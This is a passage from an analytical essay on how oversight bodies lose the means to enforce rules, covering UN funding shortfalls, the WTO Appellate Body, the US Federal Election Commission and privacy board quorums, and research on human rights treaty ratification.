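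Such a shortage affects some kinds of work more than others. Staff salaries take about 70 per cent of the regular budget, and the UN pays them first. Singapore's representative told the budget committee in 2025, according to the United Nations, that the organisation could operate at only 83 per cent of its approved budget. If salaries were paid in full, the missing 17 per cent would have to come from the other 30 per cent, cutting it by more than half. That remainder pays for things like travel, so monitors may keep their posts but be unable to make visits.

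An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return unspent funds to its members as credits against later dues, even to members that had not paid. In a simplified case, members approve a budget of $100 million but pay only $80 million, which the UN spends. The other $20 million counts as unspent, although it never arrived. The UN has to credit that amount to members, so it can collect at most $80 million towards a later budget of the same size. If members again pay only four-fifths of what they owe, it receives $64 million.

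Late payment could also trigger the rule. China paid its 2024 dues in full, but not until 27 December, too late for the UN to spend the money that year. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work*, this was the main reason the UN had to return $300 million in 2026, nearly a tenth of that year's regular budget.

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on unspent funds for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns them only when it has the cash. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), UN controller Chandramouli Ramanathan said that without the change the UN would have given back $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. He also warned that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless more members paid.

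Large payments then arrived in September, including $725 million from the United States and $641.4 million from China. The American payment was slightly less than the country's share for one year, which is about $759 million (22 per cent of a $3.45 billion budget). Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that India told the budget committee in October that unpaid dues to the regular budget stood at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member owed over 90 per cent of them. India also said that unpaid dues for peacekeeping, which has a separate budget, had risen from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

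The UN's cash crisis comes mostly from one very large contributor, with late payers adding to it, rather than from the membership as a whole. By 30 September, 141 states had paid their regular dues in full, five more than at the same point in 2025. However, members jointly decide the budget level and whether to leave tasks unfunded.

The penalty for non-payment is also weaker for large contributors than it looks. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela did with arrears of about $38 million. Because the limit is measured in years of dues, a country whose dues are 22 per cent of the budget can withhold well over a billion dollars before it loses its vote, and a well-timed partial payment can keep it under the limit.

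### Gifts for chosen projects

Voluntary contributions made up about 80 per cent of the UN system's income in 2023, according to the mandate review, although the twenty-member example implies that they should hardly exist. Donors give this much partly because they can attach conditions. That year they earmarked over 85 per cent of their voluntary funding, restricting it to particular purposes. Earmarking lets a donor fund something it particularly values, such as a project in a friendly country or one that its parliament likes, and so gives it a reason to pay that a general gift would not.

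Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that funding rules are a way of governing an organisation. Under mandatory dues, members decide together how to spend the money. They lose this joint control when gifts are restricted, because each donor decides separately how its own gift is spent. Graham concludes that the UN has become increasingly bilateral, a set of arrangements between individual donors and UN offices. An oversight body funded by restricted gifts may have a sound charter and a respectable total budget but little money for the inspections that no donor wants to sponsor.

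Members can use these gifts to support an organization as well as to starve it of money. Graham's later article, *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, studies how the rules changed at the UN's economic development institutions. She argues that states that viewed the UN favourably and wanted to expand its work had reason to introduce flexible funding, and that states that wanted to restrain it did not drive the change. A friendly government that can't persuade the others to raise everyone's dues can still pay for a programme itself. The weakness may appear only later, when the programme depends on a few donors who can leave.

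Daugirdas sees a particular danger when staff judge the members, because they may hold back criticism for fear of losing gifts. Her clearest example is from 2016, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon published a list of parties to armed conflict that had committed grave violations against children. The list included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN counterterrorism and humanitarian relief unless Ban removed the coalition. He removed it, and said publicly that he had considered the risk to millions of other children if countries withdrew money from UN programmes. The threat worked even though the gifts funded other programmes, not the list.

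Dependence on voluntary contributions doesn't always keep an oversight body from criticising its members. The World Health Organization, which got more than 80 per cent of its money from voluntary contributions when Daugirdas wrote, largely avoids criticising its members in public. Its reports on how countries follow the rules for disease outbreaks don't name the countries. But the head of the UN human rights office criticises governments fairly often, even though the office got 63 per cent of its $179 million budget for 2019 from voluntary contributions. This may be because public criticism is an essential part of the job. The number of donors may also matter. Qatar and Saudi Arabia together supplied more than 80 per cent of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, and commentators have linked this to the office's weak interest in abuses committed in the name of counterterrorism.

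Neither the World Health Organization nor the human rights office publishes the conditions that individual donors set, so these claims are hard for outsiders to test. Daugirdas therefore wants formal rules on gifts from states, starting with disclosure of current practice. The World Health Organization already bars gifts from private companies for its work on standards, but it has no similar rule for governments. Officials handle those gifts case by case, which leaves them to object to conditions set by governments whose money they need.

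Governments have also made written promises about how they give. In the Funding Compact of 2019, UN members set a target of putting 30 per cent of certain voluntary funding into pooled funds, which combine money from several donors and are less tied to any one donor's wishes. The share in 2023 was below 10 per cent. The World Health Organization also received less than it had hoped from a category of unrestricted gifts that its head could use to fill gaps. These made up only 4 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2016 and 2017.

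This also makes published budgets hard to interpret. Goetz and Patz note that the World Health Organization's adopted budget is a target for what it hopes to raise and spend, not money it already has. They count over a dozen terms in the UN system for core and non-core contributions and types of budget. An approved budget may be much higher than the cash an office received and could freely use, so comparisons of its mandate with its resources should use the cash figure.

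### Human rights monitoring in the cash crisis

The UN human rights treaty bodies are ten committees of independent experts that check how states carry out the main human rights treaties, chiefly by examining reports the states must submit. The experts work without pay, but they need meeting rooms, travel, interpreters and staff. In 2014 the General Assembly adopted what looks like a good remedy for unfunded work, resolution 68/268, which ties each committee's meeting time, and the staff to support it, to its workload. The basic formula allows one week for every 2.5 state reports, plus two weeks for other duties, with extra time for individual complaints and a margin for backlogs.

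A committee that receives 20 reports a year would get ten weeks, eight to examine the reports and two for its other duties. If the number of reports rose to 30, it would get 14 weeks without having to win a separate political argument for the extra time. This is much better than being given an additional task within existing resources.

The formula for meeting time has two weaknesses. It counts only the reports that states submit, so governments that fail to submit the reports they owe reduce both the committee's apparent workload and the time it receives. It also determines only the time the Assembly approves, which the committee may not get if members don't pay. If a committee entitled to ten weeks could meet for only 83 per cent of that time, it would have 8.3 weeks. After two weeks of other duties, it could examine about 16 reports instead of 20. The actual cuts in 2025 and 2026 were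 not this proportional, but the example shows how a cash shortage can reduce a committee's work even when the formula stays the same.

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, described the damage in early 2026. The UN human rights office reported that its monitoring work had fallen by more than half in 2025. It also told states that it would have to cut interpretation drastically, including sign language and live captioning. The committee on disability rights replied that the cuts would hamper its work and amount to discrimination. The treaty bodies had already issued warnings as a group.

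Meanwhile, members kept creating new duties. In February 2025 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of elected member states, set up a commission of inquiry at an emergency session to investigate atrocities in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. In March over 70 states pledged to prioritise "adequate, sufficient and sustainable funding" for human rights work. By the end of the year the commission had no staff. Many of the UN's other investigative bodies reported working with 30 to 60 per cent of their intended staff.

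Human Rights Watch, which has a stake in the argument, says that recent cuts have hit human rights work disproportionately hard. The example of the Congo commission doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, because the commission had a written duty and no one to carry it out. The research on human rights treaties addresses the separate question of whether better-funded committees would change how governments behave.

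### The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its members created an Implementation Support Unit with three staff in 2006 and agreed to add a fourth post in 2022. The Geneva-based unit organises meetings, helps states with their national laws and collects members' yearly declarations about their laboratories and other relevant activities. More than 180 states share the convention's yearly budget, which is a few million dollars at most. Members have still fallen into arrears, and in 2018 they set up a reserve fund of voluntary contributions to keep the convention's work going when dues come in late.

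These sums are so small that inability to pay can't explain much. The size of the staff can't be a sign of bloat either. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the sister treaty on chemical weapons, has inspected over 5,000 industrial facilities, according to the UN's mandate review.

The biological unit carries out no inspections, and more money alone would not change that, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no system of verification. States spent years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence work and companies' confidential information at risk. In terms of the twenty-member example, they expected the harms of inspection to outweigh its benefits. The objection may have been sincere, since biological facilities are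 hard to inspect. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory can do a good deal of harm.

The unit is therefore a weaker example of decoupling than its small size suggests. Members pay for little more than a secretariat because a secretariat is what they agreed to have. Most of the gap comes from the written commitment itself, which imposes a total ban but does not promise to check compliance. Unpaid contributions are a separate and smaller funding failure.

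### A fund that came with the duty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and objected to paying for new equipment. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra costs of complying. Richer countries finance it through contributions based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget among members, and a committee with equal seats for developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money. The parties set the fund's budget for three years at a time and agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

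In the twenty-member example, suppose compliance would cost ten poorer members $0.12 million each and the ten richer ones nothing. Without the fund, the poorer members would lose $0.02 million each and vote no, while the richer ones would gain $0.10 million each. If each richer member pays a poorer one $0.03 million through the fund, the poorer members gain $0.01 million each, the richer ones still gain $0.07 million each, and all twenty vote yes. The fund can win over members that ordinary dues would not because it reduces the cost of complying as well as spreading the cost of inspection.

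The promise of funding seems to have helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. Both had stayed out, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed on the fund. The world has since phased out nearly all production and use of the chemicals that the original protocol covered. Few, if any, treaties that impose costly duties on almost every state have a better record.

The fund doesn't explain all of it, however. Industrial countries, which consumed most of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, phased them out without receiving money from the fund. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and the largest developed substitutes they could sell. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, which gave hesitant governments another reason to join. Because these factors operated at the same time and almost every developing country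 was eligible for money, there is no good comparison group for isolating the fund's effect. The fund probably explains much of why large developing countries joined and met their deadlines, but not much of why industrial countries acted first.

Funded commitments still needed checking. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to close its CFC production. The measurements came from research stations that neither the producers nor the fund controlled. Emissions fell after the findings became public and Chinese authorities acted.

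Such a fund can also solve only some problems. It works well when the obstacle is the price of new machinery, which engineers can estimate and others can pay. Richer members can't sensibly compensate a state for what it fears inspectors will find in a weapons laboratory, or a government for what it would lose if it stopped imprisoning its critics.

### Waste, surplus mandates and unwillingness

Governments that withhold money from a body often say it is wasteful. Republican politicians in the United States have long called the UN wasteful and ineffective, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. In January 2026, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said that "the days of blank checks to the UN are over".

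The UN's own figures support part of this complaint. Budget documents cite nearly 4,000 resolutions and other sources of mandates, more than 85 per cent of which have no instructions on when to review or end the work. About 50 citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which expired in 2015. The Secretariat published over 1,100 reports in 2024, and nearly 65 per cent of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads. Some of the shortage therefore comes from members' reluctance to end old tasks. The Secretariat also admits that the Secretary-General has seldom used his existing power to propose cuts. Goetz and Patz also attribute shortages to refugee crises and natural disasters, which create demands nobody budgeted for.

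Waste doesn't account for the size of the funding gap. The direct costs of all UN meetings and reports came to more than $360 million in 2024, a little over a tenth of the regular budget. In 2025 members failed to pay 23.3 per cent of their dues, so the UN could have abolished every meeting and report and still have been short. Cutting off money is also a clumsy way to remove waste, because the organisation cuts whatever it can stop quickly, such as travel and field visits, and keeps what the rules oblige it to do. It may therefore cancel a useful inspection while still producing a useless report that its mandate requires.

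How a member treats the mandate itself is a better guide to its motives. A government that thinks a mandate is worthless can propose ending it, name the savings and accept the criticism. In January 2026, Donald Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies, calling many of them ineffective or hostile. He was openly dropping a commitment, so this wasn't decoupling for those bodies. But the United States remains a member of the UN and still owes its dues to the regular budget.

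Concern about waste is a weaker defense for members that create duties and then don't pay for them. By the end of 2025, 42 states had not paid their dues for the year. Human Rights Watch counted eight of them as members of the Human Rights Council, which sets up investigations such as the one in Congo. Some of the eight may have been too poor or too deep in crisis to pay.

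## How enforcement stops while the rules stay in force

Even a well-funded oversight body can leave every breach unpunished, because its members usually have to approve any punishment. Those members, or the people who appoint them, can prevent approval without repealing a rule or cutting a budget.

### Why more inspectors may not help

A party that thinks only about money obeys a rule when it expects a breach to cost more than compliance. Economists have reasoned about crime in this way since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. Let *p* be the chance that someone finds a breach, *q* the chance that the body acts on it, *S* the penalty and *c* the cost of complying. The party complies for fear of the penalty only if

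*p* × *q* × *S* > *c*

Suppose a ferry line must spend $20 million on repairs, and the penalty for skipping them is $100 million. Inspectors find half of all breaches, but the members agree to punish only one in ten of the breaches found. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million, so the line saves $15 million on average by ignoring the rule.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected penalty | Cheaper to comply? |
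|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5m | No |
| Inspectors find twice as many breaches | 1.0 | 0.1 | $10m | No |
| Members act on half of the breaches found | 0.5 | 0.5 | $25m | Yes |

Doubling *p* here means finding every breach, so more inspection cannot raise the expected penalty above $10 million. If the members instead act more often, the line has reason to comply once *q* passes 0.4. A bigger fine would also work in principle, but it would have to exceed $400 million, and no fine is big enough if *q* is zero.

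The condition leaves out reputation, habit and belief in the rule. Reputation is the easiest to add. If a published finding costs the line *R* in lost bookings, whether or not the members punish it, the condition becomes *p* × (*q* × *S* + *R*) > *c*. With the starting numbers, the line complies once *R* exceeds $30 million. If inspectors find every breach, that threshold falls to $10 million. So more inspectors can help a body that never punishes anyone, if it can publish what they find and customers care. Habit and belief don't depend on *q* from one year to the next, though both may weaken when people see others break the rule without being punished.

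### Ways to stop a decision

The least conspicuous way to lower *q* is to leave seats vacant. This takes no vote, and whoever appoints members can always say they are still looking for good candidates. Removing members has the same effect more quickly. In July 2026 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, and its one remaining Republican resigned. KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the president could remove people who were not "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. The official cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling from the previous month that gave presidents more power to remove members of independent agencies.

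Vacancies do the most damage when they leave a body without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make decisions. Quorums are useful because they keep two or three people from acting on everyone's behalf. But in a body with six seats and a quorum of four, the first two departures may change little, while a third prevents the body from making decisions.

A body with no vacancies can also deadlock. If it has six members, three from each of two parties, and a decision needs four votes, the three members of either party can block it by all voting against it.

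A unanimity rule obstructs enforcement more when the accused has a vote. Under the world trade rules in force before 1995, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required everyone's consent. Excluding the accused from the vote solves this only if no other member will block the decision on its behalf. In the European Union, all the governments except the accused must agree before they can find that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's basic values. Hungary and Poland both faced such proceedings for several years, and each could count on the other to vote against a finding.

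Finally, members may hold a power and never use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of any site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse. The inspectors have the staff and equipment, yet no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government may fear that its target will demand an inspection in return, or fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The power may still deter cheating, but nobody can tell how well an inspection would work.

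### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and settles their trade disputes in two stages. A panel hears the complaint, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they removed the accused member's power to block a case alone, but that member can still delay one. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States objected on 24 November to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

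Appointments to the Appellate Body still need consensus, so one government can stop them. The United States opposed the reappointment of one member in 2016 and has blocked the selection of new members since 2017. Seats stayed empty as terms ended, and in December 2019 membership fell from three to one, too few to hear an appeal. The last member left in November 2020.

This let losing governments block rulings by appealing them. The WTO can't adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal has finished, and an appeal to a body without members never finishes. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. In the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, including four in the past year. The United States itself made such appeals in January 2023, against rulings on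 its steel and aluminium tariffs.

American officials say the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations that the members never agreed to. In October 2026 they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. One long-running dispute concerns "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports. Officials compare the price of each sale with a fair price, but count any sale above the fair price as a difference of zero instead of letting it offset the cheap ones, which raises the duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, and the United States replied that no agreement forbade it. The American complaint is hard to dismiss as one president's pretext, because the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all blocked appointments.

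On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body. It argued that the dispute rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise, and that talks about reform are no reason to wait. The United States refused again.

A member that blocks enforcement is in an open dispute if it publicly states its objection and objects to the commitment itself. The American refusal to appoint Appellate Body members mostly meets that standard, since the complaint is detailed, public and long-standing. The WTO still has a policy-practice gap, because its rules entitle every member to an appeal and no member has been able to get one for almost seven years. Appealing "into the void", which means appealing a panel ruling while the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case, is harder to defend as a dispute about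 the body's powers. The losing government could accept the ruling or agree to arbitration, and it is using the rules to avoid both.

In 2020 some members, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. It had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general argued that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the main benefit is that these members have given up appealing into the void. She may be right, although the governments that joined were probably the readiest to accept rulings anyway. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not help Brazil with its tariff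 case.

The rest of the system has continued to operate. In the two years before the director-general spoke, members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes among themselves. In the deterrence condition, *q* fell in 2019 but remained above zero, and it now depends heavily on the defendant.

### The US Federal Election Commission

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce campaign finance law. Under the U.S. Code section *Federal Election Commission*, the president appoints its six members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, sue, make a rule or issue a formal opinion on what the law allows.

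The four-vote threshold caused trouble long before the seats emptied. The Hill's *Election agency limps into 2020 cycle* reports that in 2019 the commission's Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, complained that its Republican members were "against enforcement". The Republicans had blocked new limits because, they said, the limits went beyond what Congress had approved. Michael Toner, a former Republican chairman, defended the four-vote rule as a guard against partisan enforcement. The National Law Review's *Inside the Federal Election Commission* reports that the two Democrats who now make up the whole commission agree with him about the equal split between the parties. A commissioner who votes no because he reads the law narrowly is openly disputing its meaning, using a vote the law gave him.

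The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in 2025 without any commissioner voting for that outcome. Garrett (2025) gives the sequence in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned on 20 January to work for the vice president. Trump removed Weintraub, effective 31 January. Allen Dickerson, another Republican, left when his term ended on 30 April, although the law allowed him to stay until a successor arrived. His departure left three members, too few for a quorum. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left on 3 October. If Weintraub had stayed and the others had left when they did, the commission would have kept its quorum until October.

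A White House spokesperson explained Weintraub's removal by saying that Trump had decided whom he wanted as chair and that it wasn't her. Weintraub says the removal was illegal. The commission had lost its quorum three times before, for six to nine months each time. The current loss had lasted 19 months by November 2026, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays reports in The Independent and The New York Times.

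During such periods, the commission's Directive 10 lets the remaining members approve routine business such as contracts and budget estimates, but only if the majority includes more than one party. Commissioners wrote the rule to stop one party from taking over a depleted commission. The FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) points out that both remaining members belong to the same party, which had never happened before. As a result, they can't approve even the routine business needed to run the office.

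CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties in the 12 months before it lost its quorum. Since then it has resolved no cases and imposed no new penalties. The backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. UA.News reports that the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court is approaching in 95 cases. After an earlier lapse, more than 450 cases were waiting, and Shana Broussard, the current chair, recalls in Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair* that it took a year to clear 60 per cent of them. Some of the 95 cases could therefore expire even if a quorum returns soon.

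The commission is close to a natural test of the deterrence condition, because *p* has changed much less than *q*. Campaigns must still report their finances, and staff still publish the reports and accept complaints. *q* has fallen a long way but not quite to zero, since a future commission could punish a recent breach and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. People whose complaints go unanswered can sue the commission, and Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum* notes that the commission needs four votes to authorise its lawyers to defend such a case. *S* was never large. A million dollars over 180 closed cases averages less than $6,000 a case, so restoring the quorum would not by itself deter a well-funded campaign.

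Evidence on how campaigns have responded is thin. Adav Noti, a former lawyer at the commission who now runs a group that files complaints with it, told CBS News that there was "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". He also said the commission rarely acted quickly on complaints even when it had all its members. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, wrote to ask whether she could spend campaign money on childcare, and said she didn't want to get in trouble. She kept asking after the commission had lost the power to answer, so some people evidently still try to follow the rules, whether from fear of a penalty, habit or respect for the law.

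Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had held no hearing on either. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* quotes a source familiar with the committee's work who blamed "paperwork issues." Confirming both would bring the commission back to four members, but every important decision would then need all four votes, so any one commissioner could block it. The reasons given for the vacancies concern personnel and procedure, not objections to the campaign finance law. That makes the long vacancy a much clearer case of decoupling than the earlier split votes.

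### The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, to see whether they respect people's rights. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party, and it needs three for a quorum. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, under both a Republican and a Democratic president.

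In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left one Republican. Without a quorum the board can't start new reviews or issue formal reports. Its backlog consists of surveillance programmes that nobody on the board has examined, and outsiders can't count them because many are secret. This backlog can't be compared with the FEC's queue of cases, because the board doesn't rule on complaints.

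Two of the three members sued. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, says that Trump fired them without cause. A trial judge sided with them in May 2025, and the government appealed. In November 2026, their lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had shown it meant the board to be independent by taking it out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause in its founding law that said members served at the pleasure of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The administration replies that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who help him exercise it. The *Slaughter* ruling strengthens this argument.

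Who controls the board is an open dispute with serious arguments on both sides, but the dispute does not cover leaving the seats empty. A president who can remove members at will can also nominate replacements he trusts, so winning the dispute would give him no reason to keep the board below its quorum.

The board also mattered outside the United States. Since 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has let companies send personal data from Europe to America. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier agreements, partly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the new one, it cited the privacy board among the checks on those agencies. In an executive order, the US president had asked the board to review the agencies' new privacy procedures and to conduct an annual review of the process for handling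 Europeans' complaints.

The framework stayed in force after the board lost its quorum. More than 3,700 companies and other organisations were using it in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). European regulators have asked the European Commission to review it, but their letter of July 2026 concerns the *Slaughter* ruling and the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' privacy promises, rather than the board's lost quorum (Hunton, *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The regulators wrote that working, independent supervisors are a key factor in deciding whether a country protects data well enough. The same reasoning would apply to the privacy board.

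A European Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, answered that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework and has less to do with government access to data. Her answer does not resolve concerns about the privacy board, which worked on government access. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has a case on government access before Europe's highest court, challenging the American court that hears Europeans' complaints and the bulk collection of data. But EU courts normally judge such an approval on the facts at the time it was given, in this case 2023, when the board had a quorum. The European Commission is responsible for responding to later changes, and it can suspend or withdraw its approval whenever it finds that protection has weakened. Klingvall said the effects of the ruling were under "ongoing assessment", and the approval remains in force.

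## What human rights treaties show about promises without enforcement

The main United Nations human rights treaties never gave anyone enforcement powers, unlike the trade, election and privacy bodies described above, which had such powers and lost the use of them. The treaties' expert committees can question governments about their reports and publish their views, provided they have the money to meet. They can't fine a state or withhold anything it wants. Almost every government has ratified several of these treaties, formally accepting them as binding, and researchers have records of how governments behaved before and after. These records are the largest body of statistical evidence on commitments with weak enforcement.

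Two of the treaties come up repeatedly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, protects life, liberty, free speech and fair trials, among other things. The Convention against Torture came into force in 1987.

### How researchers measure the effect of a promise

A typical study starts with a score for repression. Coders read the yearly country reports of the US State Department or Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation. They then place each country on a five-step scale according to how common political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment were that year. One country in one year makes one observation, called a country-year. The researcher adds the date on which each country ratified each treaty and estimates an equation of this form:

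score = *a* + *b* × ratified + controls + error

Here *b* is the average difference between country-years with and without ratification, after allowing for the controls. These usually include wealth, population, trade, democracy and war, and often the country's earlier score.

Researchers have to control for differences between countries because governments choose whether to ratify. Suppose ten rich democracies where the police rarely torture anyone ratify a treaty, and ten poor dictatorships where they often do stay out. The ratifiers would have less torture even if the treaty had changed nothing. Comparing countries with similar wealth and levels of democracy accounts for those differences, but not for ones that nobody measured, such as a leader's plans. The treaty can look effective if a new president ratifies it after already deciding to end torture, or harmful if a president ratifies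 it to deflect criticism before a crackdown.

### Ratifiers compared with other states

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights. The table gives some of the averages, before any controls. Lower scores mean better conduct.

| Treaty | What the score measures | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
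| Genocide Convention | Genocide (0 to 5) | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Convention against Torture | Torture (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials (1 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Limits on civil liberty (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| American regional torture convention | Torture (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.65 |

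Countries that had ratified the worldwide treaties did better on average than those that had not, although the gap for torture was only 0.06 points. Countries that had ratified the two regional treaties at the bottom did worse. After Hathaway controlled for other influences on conduct, ratification was quite often associated with worse practices than otherwise expected.

Hathaway also found that, among countries with a democracy score of at least six out of ten, those with the most torture were about as likely as those with the least to have ratified the Convention against Torture (51 and 49 per cent). But they were much less likely to have accepted Article 21, an optional clause that allows other member states to file complaints against them (2 per cent, compared with 42 per cent).

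### The paradox of empty promises

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999 to test two ideas that they together called a "paradox of empty promises". The first was that governments ratify treaties as window dressing, because ratification earns them legitimacy, nobody punishes them for ignoring the treaty, and critics may find it harder to press for more. The second was that these empty promises still help campaigners. As more governments sign, each finds it harder to dismiss criticism of torture as foreign interference, and groups such as Amnesty can embarrass a government with standards it has accepted.

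They counted how many of six core treaties each state had ratified, and measured its links to civil society by the number of international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. States that had ratified more treaties had worse scores, and states with more memberships had better ones. The table shows the estimated chance of widespread repression, the middle step of the scale, for a state with average wealth, trade, population and past conduct. "Strong links" means more memberships than three-quarters of the states in the data.

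| Type of state | No treaties, no links | Six treaties, no links | No treaties, strong links | Six treaties, strong links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 21% | 33% | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy | 32% | 46% | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used the term "radical decoupling" for cases where a treaty has the opposite of its intended effect. But they acknowledged that their data couldn't show whether ratification encouraged repression or simply failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent.

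The evidence for the hopeful half of the paradox is also limited. Strong links to international organisations lower the chance of widespread repression by seven to nine percentage points, while ratifying six treaties raises it by 12 to 14, so a democracy with both has a higher estimated chance than one with neither. It is also uncertain whether the links reduce repression, because people can join international organisations more easily where the government doesn't imprison activists. And the 2005 model assumes that memberships have the same effect whether or not a state has ratified any treaties, so it can't show that campaigners use the treaty commitments.

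Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, came closer to testing that. They estimated how the effect of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights varied with the number of non-governmental organisations in a country. Ratification was associated with more repression in countries with few organisations and less in countries with many. By their published coefficients, the association changed direction at roughly 450 organisations (0.909 ÷ 0.002). One would expect this if local and international groups used the treaty, although countries with many such groups also differ from the others in other ways.

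### The worst abusers fifteen years later

In their 2007 study, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui mainly wanted to find out whether the most repressive governments simply need more time to improve after ratifying a treaty. Leaders may have to change their minds, and police and courts may have to learn new ways of working. Such progress could come in bursts that a steady trend line would miss. They therefore estimated the effect of ratification separately for each delay from one to fifteen years, using only states that were already repressive when they ratified. Their data covered 182 states from 1976 to 2003.

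The study found no clear effect of either the covenant or the torture convention at any time lag. A state at the most violent end of the scale had about a 50 per cent chance of making some improvement, whether or not it had joined either treaty. Among these repressive states, neither democratic institutions nor strong civil society made the treaties reliably effective. An optional addition to the covenant, which allows victims to complain to the committee, made no detectable difference either.

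These estimates are too imprecise to show that the true effect is zero. One year after a repressive state joins the Convention against Torture, the estimated effect is −0.019, with a standard error of 0.238. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 per cent lower odds of a worse score to about 56 per cent higher odds, so a modest benefit could go undetected. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also acknowledge that the treaties may have kept some governments from becoming even more violent.

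### Why repressive governments sign

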